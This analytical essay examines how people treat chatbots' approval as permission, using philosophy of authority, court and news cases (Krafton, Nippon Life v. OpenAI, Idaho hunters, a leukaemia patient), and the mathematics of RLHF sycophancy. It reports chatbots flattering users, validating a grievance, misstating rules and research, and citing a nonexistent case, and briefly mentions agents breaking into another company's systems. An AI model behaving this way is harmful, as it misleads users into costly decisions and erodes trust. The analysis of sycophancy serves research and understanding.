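# Chatbots as perceived authorities that license users to break established rules

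## What a chatbot's "yes" can and cannot permit

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People use chatbots to draft letters and look things up, and also to find out whether they may do something, such as deduct a home office from their taxes, run two accounts on a selling platform, or leave a job without working the notice period. In most such cases, the decision belongs to a *rule-holder*, the person or body entitled to make, apply or waive the rule, such as a landlord, court, agency or platform. A user who acts on a chatbot's approval without the rule-holder's agreement may be relying on a *false permission*, which is a belief that the rules allow an act because a source approved it, when that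 source misreported the rule or had no power to waive it.

Some users ask the chatbot itself for permission. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a group of users who asked "can I" and "may I" about basic decisions, wrote "you know better than me", and called the program "Master" or "guru", among other titles. They did this when discussing daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety. Treating the AI as an authority whose judgement ranks above one's own is called *authority projection*. These conversations are extreme, and software wrote the summary describing them, which the researchers lightly edited. Someone who asks whether a lease allows a lodger need not be submitting to anything, but people usually ask "may I?" of someone who can refuse.

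### Expertise and the power to permit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities from practical ones. A theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. An earlier version of the entry adds that a layman is free to take or leave an expert's advice, and that an expert may advise people on their duties without imposing any.

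Practical authority rests on what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change people's rights and duties by following some recognised procedure. Promising and consent are examples. A promise creates a new duty, while consent can create a permission. If the owner of a bicycle agrees to let a friend ride it, the friend gains a permission that no knowledge of bicycles or of the owner could have given her. Below, *expertise* means knowing what a rule requires or allows, and the *power to permit* means being able to change what someone may do under it.

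Knowing a rule and having the power to waive it are separate things. A landlord who has forgotten half the lease can still waive a clause in it, but a property lawyer can't, however well she knows the lease. Doctors are mostly like the lawyer, since a patient who ignores medical advice may be unwise but usually breaks no rule. Prescriptions are an exception, because a doctor's signature changes what a pharmacist may dispense.

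Most theorists of authority hold that a legitimate directive gives a "content-independent" reason, one whose force comes from who issued the directive, whatever its merits. Permission works in much the same way. A landlord who agrees to a sublet for a silly reason has still permitted it. But if a lease bans subletting, an expert, however eminent, who mistakenly tells the tenant that it is allowed does not lift the ban.

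The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer gives an example in which the same words have different effects depending on who says them. At a board meeting, the chairman proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the silence counts as consent. If a window washer swings in through the window and makes the same proposal, the board's silence commits nobody to anything, even if the date is a good one. Brilmayer was attacking a theory of how states acquire authority, but the point also applies to a chatbot's "yes".

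A source does not gain the power to permit something just because someone treats it as having that power. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, discusses a case from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in which a person in love may take the beloved's request as settling what to do, even though the beloved has no normative power over her. McMyler relies on a definition by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Roughly, an act exercises a normative power only if it belongs to a type that people would generally perform only when they want to bring about the change in question. Signing a contract qualifies, which is why someone can bind herself by signing without realising it. A chatbot's "go ahead" about a lease between two other parties does not qualify, however much authority the user projects onto the chatbot.

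### A tenant asks whether she may sublet

Suppose a tenant whose lease bars subletting takes a summer job in another city. She asks a chatbot whether she may sublet her flat for three months, and the reply begins "Yes, you can". This could be a statement of the rule, an opinion that subletting would be reasonable, or a purported waiver of the ban.

Taken as a report, the reply is a claim that her lease and the local law allow the sublet. A good report is accurate, current and complete, including any conditions, such as a requirement for written consent. The reply may describe what leases usually contain rather than what hers contains, apply another country's law, or omit the one exception that covers her building. She can check the reply against her lease, and if the lease has a clause against subletting, the reply was wrong about the lease. She may also have to check the statute, since legislation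 can override a clause in a lease. If it does, the "yes" may be right after all, even if a letting agent insists otherwise. Her permission would then come from the statute, though the chatbot would have helped her by finding it.

An opinion that subletting is reasonable calls for a different test, which is whether it weighs the considerations that matter. Perhaps the flat would otherwise stand empty, the tenant can't afford two rents, and the friend who wants it is quiet and solvent. But the landlord also has an interest in knowing who lives in the building and whether the insurance covers them, and a chatbot can easily overlook this when only the tenant has described the situation. Sharma and colleagues identify a further risk with such answers, that users delegate their own moral and value judgements to the AI. Even an excellent opinion that any fair-minded person would share doesn't change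 the lease, though it gives the tenant a good argument to put to the landlord.

A chatbot that tells a tenant "don't worry about that clause" is purporting to waive it. A waiver is valid only if it comes from someone with the power to waive, covers the act in question, and reaches the person who means to rely on it. In this example, only the landlord has that power. A landlord may appoint a managing agent to exercise it, and whether a chatbot on the landlord's own website could bind the landlord is a question for the law of agency. The general-purpose chatbot on the tenant's phone has no such connection to the landlord, so its waiver fails whatever the wording. Better models can improve a chatbot's reports and opinions, but they cannot give it the power to waive the clause.

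People can shift from one reading to another without noticing, because "can" in English covers what the rules allow, what is sensible and what is physically possible. The tenant may describe her money worries and receive a sympathetic opinion. A week later she may remember it as a report about her lease, and then act as though someone had released her from the clause. This can happen even if nothing in the exchange was false.

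### What the chatbot has to go on

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust it to give the kind of answers they want. According to Sharma and colleagues, this adjustment usually relies heavily on human feedback. People choose between alternative answers, and developers use the choices to train a *preference model*, whose scores serve as the reward in training the chatbot. Developers now also train chatbots on synthetic examples generated from written specifications of good behaviour. Human feedback can encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement.

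The chatbot still hasn't seen the tenant's lease. Its training text presumably included many leases, so it can describe fairly well what leases generally contain, but hers is a private document. The training text also stops at some date, and a statute or a platform's terms may have changed since. The tenant can paste in her lease, and many chatbots can search the web for the current law. Given the clause, a chatbot may well read it better than she does. The landlord's wishes are harder to find out. He may be happy to agree to a quiet friend staying for three months, or he may have refused the same request from the flat upstairs. Until somebody asks him, there is probably nothing written down for the chatbot to find.

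### When following the chatbot makes sense

*Deference* means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own or a third party's. It is not wrong in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that children appropriately defer to their parents, and they judge deference by whether it leaves people with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values.

Raz gave the best-known account of when deference is justified. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. His answer, the "normal justification thesis", is that one person normally has authority over another if the other would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person than by trying to work from those reasons directly. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. The authority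 must base its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it directs, and getting the matter right must count for more than deciding for oneself. Raz meant the account mainly for practical authorities, but in a passage that McMyler quotes, he extended it to expert advice, which benefits only those who let it replace their own assessment of the evidence.

A chatbot can meet Raz's condition on some questions. A tenant who doesn't know how subletting differs from assigning a lease will probably do better by asking one than by guessing. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than the user to find the truth in some domain. Lange's main examples are specialised tools, such as programs that read medical scans, and it would be rash to assume the same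 of a general chatbot on every subject.

A user who is right less often than a chatbot can do well by always deferring to it, but she can do better by overriding it where she has evidence it lacks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tenant has a hundred questions about renting, and that she would get 70 right on her own while the chatbot gets 90 right. If she follows it every time, she gets 90. If she tosses a coin each time to decide whether to trust it or herself, she can expect about 80. This is the "track-record" argument for letting a better source replace one's own judgement entirely, because mixing the two lowers the score. But suppose that six of the chatbot's ten errors concern documents that she has at home and it has never seen. If she goes by the documents on those six, reads them correctly, and follows the chatbot on the rest, she gets 96.

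Lange rejects full replacement partly for this reason, and proposes that users defer by default but hold back, or reconsider, in any of four cases: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has information that the system plausibly did not consider. The last case applies to the tenant once she opens the drawer, and the third may well apply too if a housing lawyer has told her the opposite.

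To use a rule like this, she needs some idea of when the chatbot is likely to be right. Raz held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise their belief in it is haphazard. Kirby argues that Raz's writings conflict on whether this is a strict requirement, but either way it matters in practice to someone deciding whether to hand over her keys. It would help her if the chatbot had good *calibration*, meaning that its stated or perceived confidence matched how often its answers were right. If answers that sound 90 per cent sure prove correct nine times in ten, she can use that confidence to judge how far to rely on them. Lange worries that AI systems lack the markers of failure that people look for in a human expert, such as hesitation or self-doubt. People can misjudge the source in two harmful ways, by following its advice when it is wrong (*over-reliance*)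 or rejecting it when it is right (*under-reliance*).

The philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection to Raz helps show what the tenant would gain by meeting Raz's condition. In his example, a financial adviser gives a client investment instructions, and the client would do better by following them than by choosing for herself. Darwall finds it deeply counterintuitive that the client should be accountable to the adviser for ignoring them, or that the adviser could demand compliance. One reply from Raz's defenders is that the adviser offers only conditional recommendations, since the client is free not to pursue the money at all. Another is that arranging her own life may matter more than arranging it well. The dispute is about whether better judgement can give someone a say over the person being advised. The tenant would need more than that, because the right she wants to set aside belongs to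 her landlord, who has not deferred to anybody. Even if her reasons for trusting the chatbot meet Raz's condition, they concern only what she should believe.

### From the question to the appeal

Her story has five steps: question, answer, belief, act and appeal. She asks the chatbot whether she may sublet, it answers yes, and she believes it. She hands the keys to her friend. In August the landlord finds an unfamiliar name on the letterbox, and she shows him the conversation on her phone.

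None of these steps guarantees the next. The chatbot might have answered no, or asked to see the lease. She might have doubted its yes, or believed it and still kept the flat empty for fear of eviction. A screenshot produced in August is also weak evidence that the answer influenced her decision in June. If she had promised the flat to her friend before she opened the chatbot, its approval may have changed little except what she could show the landlord afterwards. Whether the law would excuse her is a separate question, but the landlord never agreed to the sublet, even if he accepts from the screenshot that she acted in good faith.

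## Cases in which users set a chatbot's answer against lawyers, doctors and regulations

The tenant is invented, but courts, wildlife agencies and newspapers have recorded real cases like hers. Few follow the five steps as neatly. One user got a sound answer from the chatbot early on and went ahead anyway, and others already had a fair idea of what they wanted when they asked. The records also differ in quality, because a judge who has heard witnesses can establish much more than one party's complaint can.

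### Krafton and the $250 million earn-out

In October 2021 Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and agreed to pay the sellers another $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's later revenue above $69.8 million, up to a total of $250 million. This additional payment, called an earn-out, would reach its maximum at a revenue of about $150 million. The contract left the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of the studio's operations, including the timing of its launches. Krafton could dismiss the three only for "cause", which the contract limited to serious matters such as intentional dishonesty, a felony or gross misconduct.

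The account of what happened next comes from court findings. Will (2026), a vice chancellor of the Delaware Court of Chancery, a business court, decided *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* after a three-day trial. The parties had agreed on some of the facts, and she found the others more likely than not to be true, the usual standard in a civil case.

In May 2025 Unknown Worlds was preparing to release *Subnautica 2* that August in "early access", selling a playable but unfinished game and improving it with players' comments. Krafton's finance staff projected that the release would bring the sellers $191.8 million in the base case and $242.2 million in the best case. Another Krafton analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase. He felt that Krafton had overpaid, feared that he would look like a "pushover", and began to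 explore ways out, including dismissing Cleveland, McGuire and Gill.

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him in writing that Krafton would very probably still owe the earn-out if the studio hit its sales target, even after a dismissal for cause. She added that the dismissal would also expose the company to a lawsuit and damage its reputation.

Kim then asked ChatGPT. He deleted the conversation, so his exact question is lost and the reply survives only in a message to Park, in which he said that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" that cancelling the earn-out would be difficult. The words "starts to" may mean that earlier replies had been more encouraging, but nobody can tell without the log. The reply he passed on described what the contract allowed, and it agreed with what Park, a colleague who knew the deal, had already told him. He complained to her that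 under such a contract Krafton could "only be dragged around".

He continued to consult ChatGPT, and at its suggestion set up an internal task force, called Project X, to either negotiate a deal on the earn-out or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". The strategy was for Krafton to present the dispute to the public as a matter of quality and the fans' trust, and to lock down access to the code and the rights to publish the game on consoles and on Steam, an online shop for PC games. Krafton was also to prepare a legal defence, log all communications and take outside advice. ChatGPT suggested ways to keep key staff, and a mix of hard and soft tactics so that moderates inside the studio would push for a compromise.

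Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On 10 June it sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they return to their old posts and lead the sequel's development. Two days later, without involving the studio, it posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely telling them that the founders were considering an invitation to return. It also took control of the game's publishing rights on Steam, which left Unknown Worlds with no practical way to release it. When settlement talks stalled, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent the dismissal letters on 1 July. The only reason it gave was that the three executives intended to release the game too early.

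The judgment's summary of ChatGPT's strategy contains no advice to dismiss anybody. Kim had begun to consider dismissals before he consulted the chatbot, and Park had already told him why they were unlikely to work. However, ChatGPT did propose the lockout. Krafton carried it out, which took away a decision that the contract had given to the studio's managers.

Will ruled against Krafton on 16 March 2026. By then Krafton had dropped its original reason for the dismissals and argued that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data. She called these justifications pretexts. Krafton had long known of the founders' reduced roles and accepted them, and the three had copied the data to protect the studio's work, kept it confidential and returned it. She reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio, including the game's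 release. She also extended the earn-out period by the length of his absence, 258 days according to a law firm's summary, Troutman's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026). She deferred the question of damages to a second phase of the case.

It is hard to call this a false permission. Kim grumbled about what Park and ChatGPT had told him, but he doesn't seem to have disputed it, and his next questions were about tactics. He also did not simply defer to ChatGPT. He ignored its caution, as he had ignored Park's, and took up its suggestions once they served his aims.

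### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer with a Japanese parent company, filed a complaint against OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The user, Graciela Dela Torre, is not a defendant. Apart from one court order, everything in the next four paragraphs comes from the insurer's allegations about what she and ChatGPT did, which are the only detailed account so far.

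Dela Torre received long-term disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow through her employer's policy until the insurer stopped paying in November 2021. She sued, and the parties settled in January 2024. She accepted a payment, gave up all further claims connected with the policy, and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which bars her from bringing the same claim again. On 3 January 2025, she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement had resulted from errors and omissions and that she wanted to challenge it. Probst replied on 7 January, denying that anyone had left out important evidence. He reminded her of the release she had signed and explained that the case could not be reopened.

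She uploaded Probst's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own perceptions). According to the complaint's paraphrase, ChatGPT answered that he had invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility for her dissatisfaction, and that this was gaslighting, meant to manipulate her emotionally.

Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. It drafted a motion under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to set aside a final judgment for a limited set of reasons. The draft argued that her former lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page, and that she had learned of some terms only when she received the agreement late. She filed it herself and followed it with 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements.

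The court refused to reopen the case on 13 February 2025. The judge wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit" and held that the settlement was valid. By then she had begun a new suit against two other companies, and in March she added the insurer, Nippon Life, to it. Nippon Life counts 44 motions, demands and similar papers in that case, as well as 14 requests that the court take formal notice of facts. One filing cited a court decision that, according to the insurer, does not exist. The insurer is seeking its costs from OpenAI, which it puts at about $300,000, and another $10 million in punitive damages. It alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, assisted an abuse of the courts and practised law without a licence.

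The insurer attributes the filings to ChatGPT largely because of their style, including a small scales-of-justice symbol like those in the chatbot's answers. It also asked ChatGPT about the doubtful court decision and received a confident summary with the same citation. This is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT drafted the filings, but much weaker evidence about why Dela Torre broke with Probst. According to the complaint, she already wanted to challenge the settlement four days before she asked about gaslighting. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's answer led her to drop the lawyer who was telling her no, and its drafting then let her continue without one.

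Dela Torre's question, whether the letter was manipulative, concerned tone and motive, and a lawyer can be unkind and still be right that a case is over. Probst had replied that Dela Torre had signed a release and that the court had dismissed the case with prejudice, both of which she could have checked. As the insurer describes it, ChatGPT's answer about gaslighting addressed neither. Dela Torre may have treated a judgement about how her lawyer had behaved towards her as evidence of whether his advice was correct, much as the tenant in the earlier example mistook an opinion about fairness for a report about her lease.

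OpenAI first said that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Reuters, as cited in Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. In May 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes both sides' arguments. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a helpful tool that widens access to justice, but argues that a system that predicts the most appropriate sequence of words can't have the knowledge and intent that the law requires for inducing a breach of contract. The insurer replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. It argues that the intent lies in how OpenAI trained the model, and alleges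 that the company knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them.

The insurer has also cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. In that report, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks that OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by praising ChatGPT's legal abilities while describing it as a mere predictor of words. The two claims may be consistent, since a book of legal forms has no intentions and can still be very useful to someone without a lawyer. Unlike ChatGPT, though, such a book can't read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her. When Kalish wrote, on 9 October 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on the request for dismissal.

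Nippon Life says OpenAI amended its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. That was more than nine months after Dela Torre uploaded Probst's letter. The insurer treats the delay as a sign of complicity because, in its view, OpenAI already knew that people were using ChatGPT this way.

### Hunting seasons in Idaho and Wyoming

State wildlife agencies publish the dates when each animal may be hunted, along with other rules, in booklets and online. In the autumn of 2025, officers in Idaho began meeting people in the field who had looked up the rules with AI tools or search engines instead. In Cowboy State Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Fools Hunters Into Shooting Ducks On The Wrong Day* (2025), Roger Phillips, the spokesman for Idaho's wildlife agency, describes duck hunters who went out when the season was closed, relying on AI answers that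 it was open.

According to American Hunter's *Game Departments Warning Hunters About AI-Generated Misinformation*, the Idaho agency traced the wrong dates to a proposal that the state never approved. In another case, it found that the rules given for an Idaho river were those for a similarly named river in Arkansas.

The Wyoming Game and Fish Department reported in *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* that AI-generated search results had presented failed bills from the state legislature's website as current law, and that some results were the opposite of the real rules. This may have happened because failed bills appear on an official website with the numbering and wording of statutes. Often the only sign that a bill never became law is a line about a vote, which may be on a different page.

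Reports differ on how Idaho dealt with the hunters. According to American Hunter, they received only warnings because the problem was new. But the same article quotes an Idaho Fish and Game notice, *Don't trust AI for hunting and fishing regulations; go to the source*, in which the agency states that incorrect information "has led to citations" (tickets). Phillips also spoke of a few citations, including some to duck hunters. The agency issues the tickets, so its account should carry more weight, though it may well have let some hunters off with a warning. It added that bad information from the internet is no excuse. In its own notice, the Wyoming department threatens fines, jail or the loss of hunting privileges, but doesn't mention anyone it had penalised.

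Phillips was reasonably cautious in saying that the hunters had "apparently" relied on AI. Nobody has published their searches or the answers, and hunters caught with a duck on the wrong day have an obvious motive to blame information they found on their phones. Idaho's notice also groups AI tools with ordinary search engines. Still, the hunters' explanation is believable because the agency found the unapproved dates.

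If that explanation is true, these hunters are the clearest example of a false permission among the four cases. A source gave them the wrong dates, so they believed the rules allowed them to shoot. No lawyer or official had told them otherwise, and they do not seem to have had a quarrel with the agency. Some may not have thought they were consulting a chatbot, since search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results.

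### A leukaemia patient and his oncologist

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, learned in 2024 that he had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often progresses slowly. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, includes interviews with his oncologist and his family. His son Ben had already told the story in *The role of AI in the death of my father*, an essay in Cognitive Resonance, his newsletter about how AI works and where it goes wrong. Joe's online medical record contains written evidence of the case, and two scientists whose work the AI cited have read what it wrote about them, though no court has examined the case.

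In August 2024, when Riley's symptoms had worsened, his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, told him it was time to start treatment. Marzbani recommended a combination of two drugs, venetoclax and obinutuzumab. Riley liked his doctor but wanted to think about it. He had lived for some forty years with an illness that no specialist could explain, which had left him sceptical of medicine.

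He was also asking several AI tools about his cancer, mainly Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers and cites sources. Neither his son nor the newspaper quotes his questions. According to Ben, Perplexity told him that he was undergoing Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which this kind of leukaemia turns into a more aggressive cancer, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of the transformation in the patient's symptoms, laboratory results or scans.

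Riley refused the treatment and sent Marzbani Perplexity's report. He told his children that there was no hurry. In the summer of 2025 Ben looked through his father's medical record and found a note from Marzbani warning that "the window of treatment may close the longer he postpones". Ben wrote to two specialists whose research Perplexity had cited. Both replied within hours and encouraged Riley to listen to his oncologist. One of them, David Bond, found that the report cited studies with little bearing on its claims and gave percentages that seemed made up. He could not recognise its summary of his own work.

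Riley knew that AI tools make mistakes, and he often read the papers they cited to see whether they supported the answers, though he had no medical training. When his son Ben objected that the report could be full of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), Riley sent him one of the cited papers as proof that it was not. The paper was real, but its authors said Perplexity had misstated its conclusion, which is much harder for an outsider to notice than a made-up title. Lange's advice to reconsider when a comparably reliable authority disagrees would have served Riley better than checking citations, since by the end three doctors were telling him the same thing.

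He changed his mind about a year after Marzbani's first recommendation, because his health was failing. The drugs quickly lowered his white blood cell count, but he had become very frail, and after a few infusions he asked for a break. He died in December 2025, with leukaemia among the official causes. A spokesperson for Perplexity said that the company was deeply saddened by his loss and remained committed to improving accuracy.

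"I don't think AI killed my father," Ben Riley wrote in Cognitive Resonance. He thought it possible, even likely, that his father would otherwise have found other research to justify staying away from hospitals. But he believes the AI probably hastened his father's decline and increased his pain. Nobody can test either judgement now. Marzbani's warning that delay carried a risk came before the outcome, so hindsight did not shape it.

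Riley broke no rule, because a competent patient may refuse treatment for any reason. He did not need permission from Perplexity or anyone else. But Perplexity misinformed him about the medical evidence, so he misunderstood the choice he was entitled to make.

### What kind of answer each user received

The chatbot misstated the rule to the duck hunters. This kind of error is the easiest to correct, because the right date is printed in a free booklet and is not open to dispute. Riley's case is similar, but the chatbot misreported medical research, and the correction had to come from people who knew that research well. A more accurate system would have given a different answer in both cases. That answer would probably have kept the hunters at home, though Riley might have kept looking.

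If the insurer's account is right, ChatGPT first validated Dela Torre's grievance. Accuracy is a less useful test of that response because no rulebook determines whether a lawyer's letter is manipulative. ChatGPT had only the letter and her side of the story, and it could have agreed with her about the tone while adding that the letter's legal points should be checked separately. There is no sign in the complaint that it did, but the insurer had no reason to mention it.

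ChatGPT gave Kim a plan for something he already wanted to do. More accuracy would not have helped, because it had already told him that the earn-out would be difficult to cancel. Much of what it then suggested, such as keeping records and seeking outside advice, is what any company in a dispute might do, and a human consultant could have drawn up a similar list. Dela Torre's later conversations were similar, because once she had dismissed her lawyers she was asking how to carry out a decision. Her plan, though, was to ask a court to reopen the case, which the court had the power to do but refused. Krafton, by contrast, took control of the studio and left the sellers to sue.

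No chatbot in the four cases claimed to be waiving a rule. Except possibly for the hunters, the users already had some inclination to act as they did before they received the answer they later relied on. Kim resented the earn-out, Dela Torre regretted her settlement, and Riley had distrusted doctors for decades. It is therefore hard to tell how much any of them would have done differently without the chatbot, and their own accounts, even where available, would not settle the question.

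### Why these cases cannot show how common this is

Each case became public because something went wrong and somebody had a reason to write it down. The sellers of Unknown Worlds stood to lose up to $250 million, and the lawsuit revealed Krafton's internal messages. Dela Torre's conversations are known because an insurer wanted to recover its legal costs. Joe Riley's son, who writes about AI for a living, tracked down the scientists the chatbot had cited, but most patients who turn down a treatment after consulting a chatbot do not have a relative who will do that. There is also no record of hunters who went out on the wrong day because of a chatbot's answer and met no officer.

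The same is true of people for whom things went well. A tenant who asks whether she may sublet, hears that she needs the landlord's consent and then gets it has no story that a newspaper would print. The good outcomes that become news tend to be dramatic. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), Bethany Crystal, a New York business owner, says she woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs and ChatGPT told her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Stories like hers are increasingly common online, but they are no better than Riley's as a guide to how often such outcomes occur, because people select both kinds of story for being remarkable.

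Kalish cites two recent studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18 per cent of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since the release of ChatGPT. This share doesn't measure how often people set a chatbot's answer against a lawyer's, because many of those filers never had a lawyer to contradict, and some of the filings may have been sound. Idaho's "few" citations can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many hunters looked up their season with an AI tool that autumn, or how many of them got the right date.

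A handful of bad cases would come to light whether one user in a thousand acted like this or one in a million. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a sample of people who had asked a chatbot about a rule or a professional's advice, chosen before the outcomes were known. They would then need to find out what the chatbot answered, whether the answer was right and what those people did next.

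## Why chatbots tend to approve what the user wants to do

Kim, Dela Torre and Riley each had some idea of what they wanted before they got the answers they acted on, and they may well have shown it in their questions. Chatbots respond to such signs, partly because of how developers train them and partly because of what users tell them and how users react to an unwelcome answer.

### From raters' choices to the chatbot's answers

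The preference model described earlier learns to predict which of two answers a human rater would pick. Its score for an answer is the reward, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with a high reward.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

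P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores as the natural logarithm of the odds. So if raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equal, that answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

A chatbot trained only for high scores can drift into strange text that happens to please the preference model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and look for the chatbot that maximises

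average reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study agreement (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). At the optimum, each answer y has the probability

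p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model answers yes to the tenant half the time and no half the time, and λ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a yes by exp(0.20/0.1), which is about 7.4. The odds rise from even to 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot answers yes about 88% of the time, even though raters preferred the yes only 55% of the time.

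The lean grows because training pushes the chatbot towards the answer raters prefer more often, even if the margin is small. With a penalty weight of 1, this chatbot would say yes 55% of the time, just as often as the raters preferred it. With a weight of 0.05, it would say yes 98% of the time. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had said yes only 1% of the time before training, a weight of 0.1 would raise that to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the shift approaches zero as the starting model approaches certainty. A model that hasn't seen the lease has good reason to be unsure about subletting, because leases and local laws differ.

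The example assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the preference model has learned them perfectly, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that all the yes answers are equally good, and that all the no answers are too. In practice, answers differ in many ways, and raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without giving it the higher average score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth, agreement is so dangerous that 99% reject it. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. But the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose agreement, and the average of these logarithms is slightly negative. Light training would therefore shift the chatbot towards correcting the user. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores could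 outweigh the averages.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available preference models favor agreement with the user. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several replies from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Sampling more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more accurate on the rest. Training a chatbot on these scores can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions while increasing it on a large minority.

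### How strongly raters favour agreement

The figure of 55% is invented, but it isn't far from what researchers have measured. The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Sharma also led the later paper *Who's in Charge?*. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected human raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no feature shifted the probability of their choosing an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

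In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. By this measure, a chatbot that tells the tenant no will score much better if it also explains why.

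Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish agreement that the user's claim deserved from agreement that it didn't. They examined three collections of human choices: votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers; HH-RLHF, which Anthropic gathered from paid crowdworkers; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. When one answer in a pair was more agreeable, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. In the worked example, a 59% preference would lead to a chatbot that says yes 97% of the time, and a 52.5% preference to one that says yes 73% of the time.

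Those percentages overstate the problem, because the answers also differed in other respects and raters often favoured agreement where the user was right. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40 to 70% of all pairs, depending on the collection. But the collections differed sharply on moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid. For these claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won.

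This difference may depend partly on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, including mistaken ones. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so the high figure there fits the conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

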